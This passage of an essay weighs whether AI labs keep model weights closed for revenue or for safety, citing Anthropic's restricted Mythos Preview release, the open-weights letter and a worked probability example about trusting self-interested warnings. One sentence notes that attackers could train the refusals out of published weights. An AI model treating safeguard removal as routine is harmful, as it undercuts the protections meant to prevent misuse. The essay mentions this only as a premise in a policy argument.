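| Google keeps its best models closed despite its advertising income | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic keeps even its oldest models closed | Weakly | No |
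| Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale and paused new releases in November | No | Yes |
| Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed, then published Muse Spark 1.2 | No, since its main business had not changed | Partly |
| OpenAI and Google signed the open-weights letter, but Anthropic did not | No | No |

Revenue explains the first two rows so well that many people look for no other reason. It explains Google's choice less well, because Google could afford to give Gemini away far more easily than OpenAI could give away its GPT models. Google does sell Gemini through its cloud business, and it may not want to help rival search engines. Still, if access fees were the whole explanation, Google's open models should be closer in capability to its best ones than they are.

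Neither explanation easily accounts for why Anthropic withholds the weights of its oldest models. These models earn little, since recent models bring in most of the revenue, and they are weaker than models anyone can download. Anthropic might not want competitors to see how it designs its models, or might not think a release is worth its engineers' time. It has also paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, as Axios notes, and authors could search published weights for passages the model had memorised. These are all ordinary business reasons, but only the first has much to do with protecting revenue.

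The best evidence that safety sometimes overrides revenue is that Anthropic refused to sell Mythos Preview to most of the customers who would have paid for it. Altman called the restricted release "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). A reputation for building models too dangerous to sell could attract customers and investors. Anthropic was also short of affordable computing power that year, which made turning customers away less costly. But Altman's explanation became less convincing once OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber tools for similar reasons.

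These decisions make it more likely that Anthropic's stated concern about misuse is sincere. They don't show that Anthropic would publish its weights if that concern disappeared, because revenue would still be a sufficient reason to keep them closed.

All three labs had the same commercial interest in closed models, but OpenAI and Google signed the letter and Anthropic did not. The letter committed nobody to publishing anything, so signing it could improve a lab's reputation with developers with almost no downside. Something other than revenue must explain the difference, such as Amodei's disagreement with the letter's claim about defenders.

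### Why motives don't settle the argument

Even if Anthropic kept Claude's weights closed purely for the money, nobody could recall published weights, and attackers could still train away the refusals. Anthropic's motive doesn't affect whether these claims are true, so a critic of the argument from irreversibility still has to show that one of its premises is false. Similarly, Nvidia's chip sales don't make open models any less useful to researchers.

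Motives matter when people have to take a company's word for something, because a warning is weak evidence if the company would have given it anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab would call its model too dangerous to publish in 90% of cases where this was true, and in 80% of cases where it was false, because the claim protects its sales. Someone who started at 50% should move only to 53% after hearing the claim (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.8). Actions that cost the company money are much better evidence than statements that earn it money. If the lab would stop selling the model in 60% of cases where it was dangerous but only 10% where it was not, seeing it do so should move the same person from 50% to 86%.

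Outsiders can check some of the relevant facts themselves by retraining an open model, repeating a published experiment or measuring how far open models trail closed ones. But they cannot check OpenAI's undisclosed threshold for "High" biological capability, or how Google would weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. The labs' revenue is a good reason to want those questions examined by independent testers whose pay doesn't depend on what they find.
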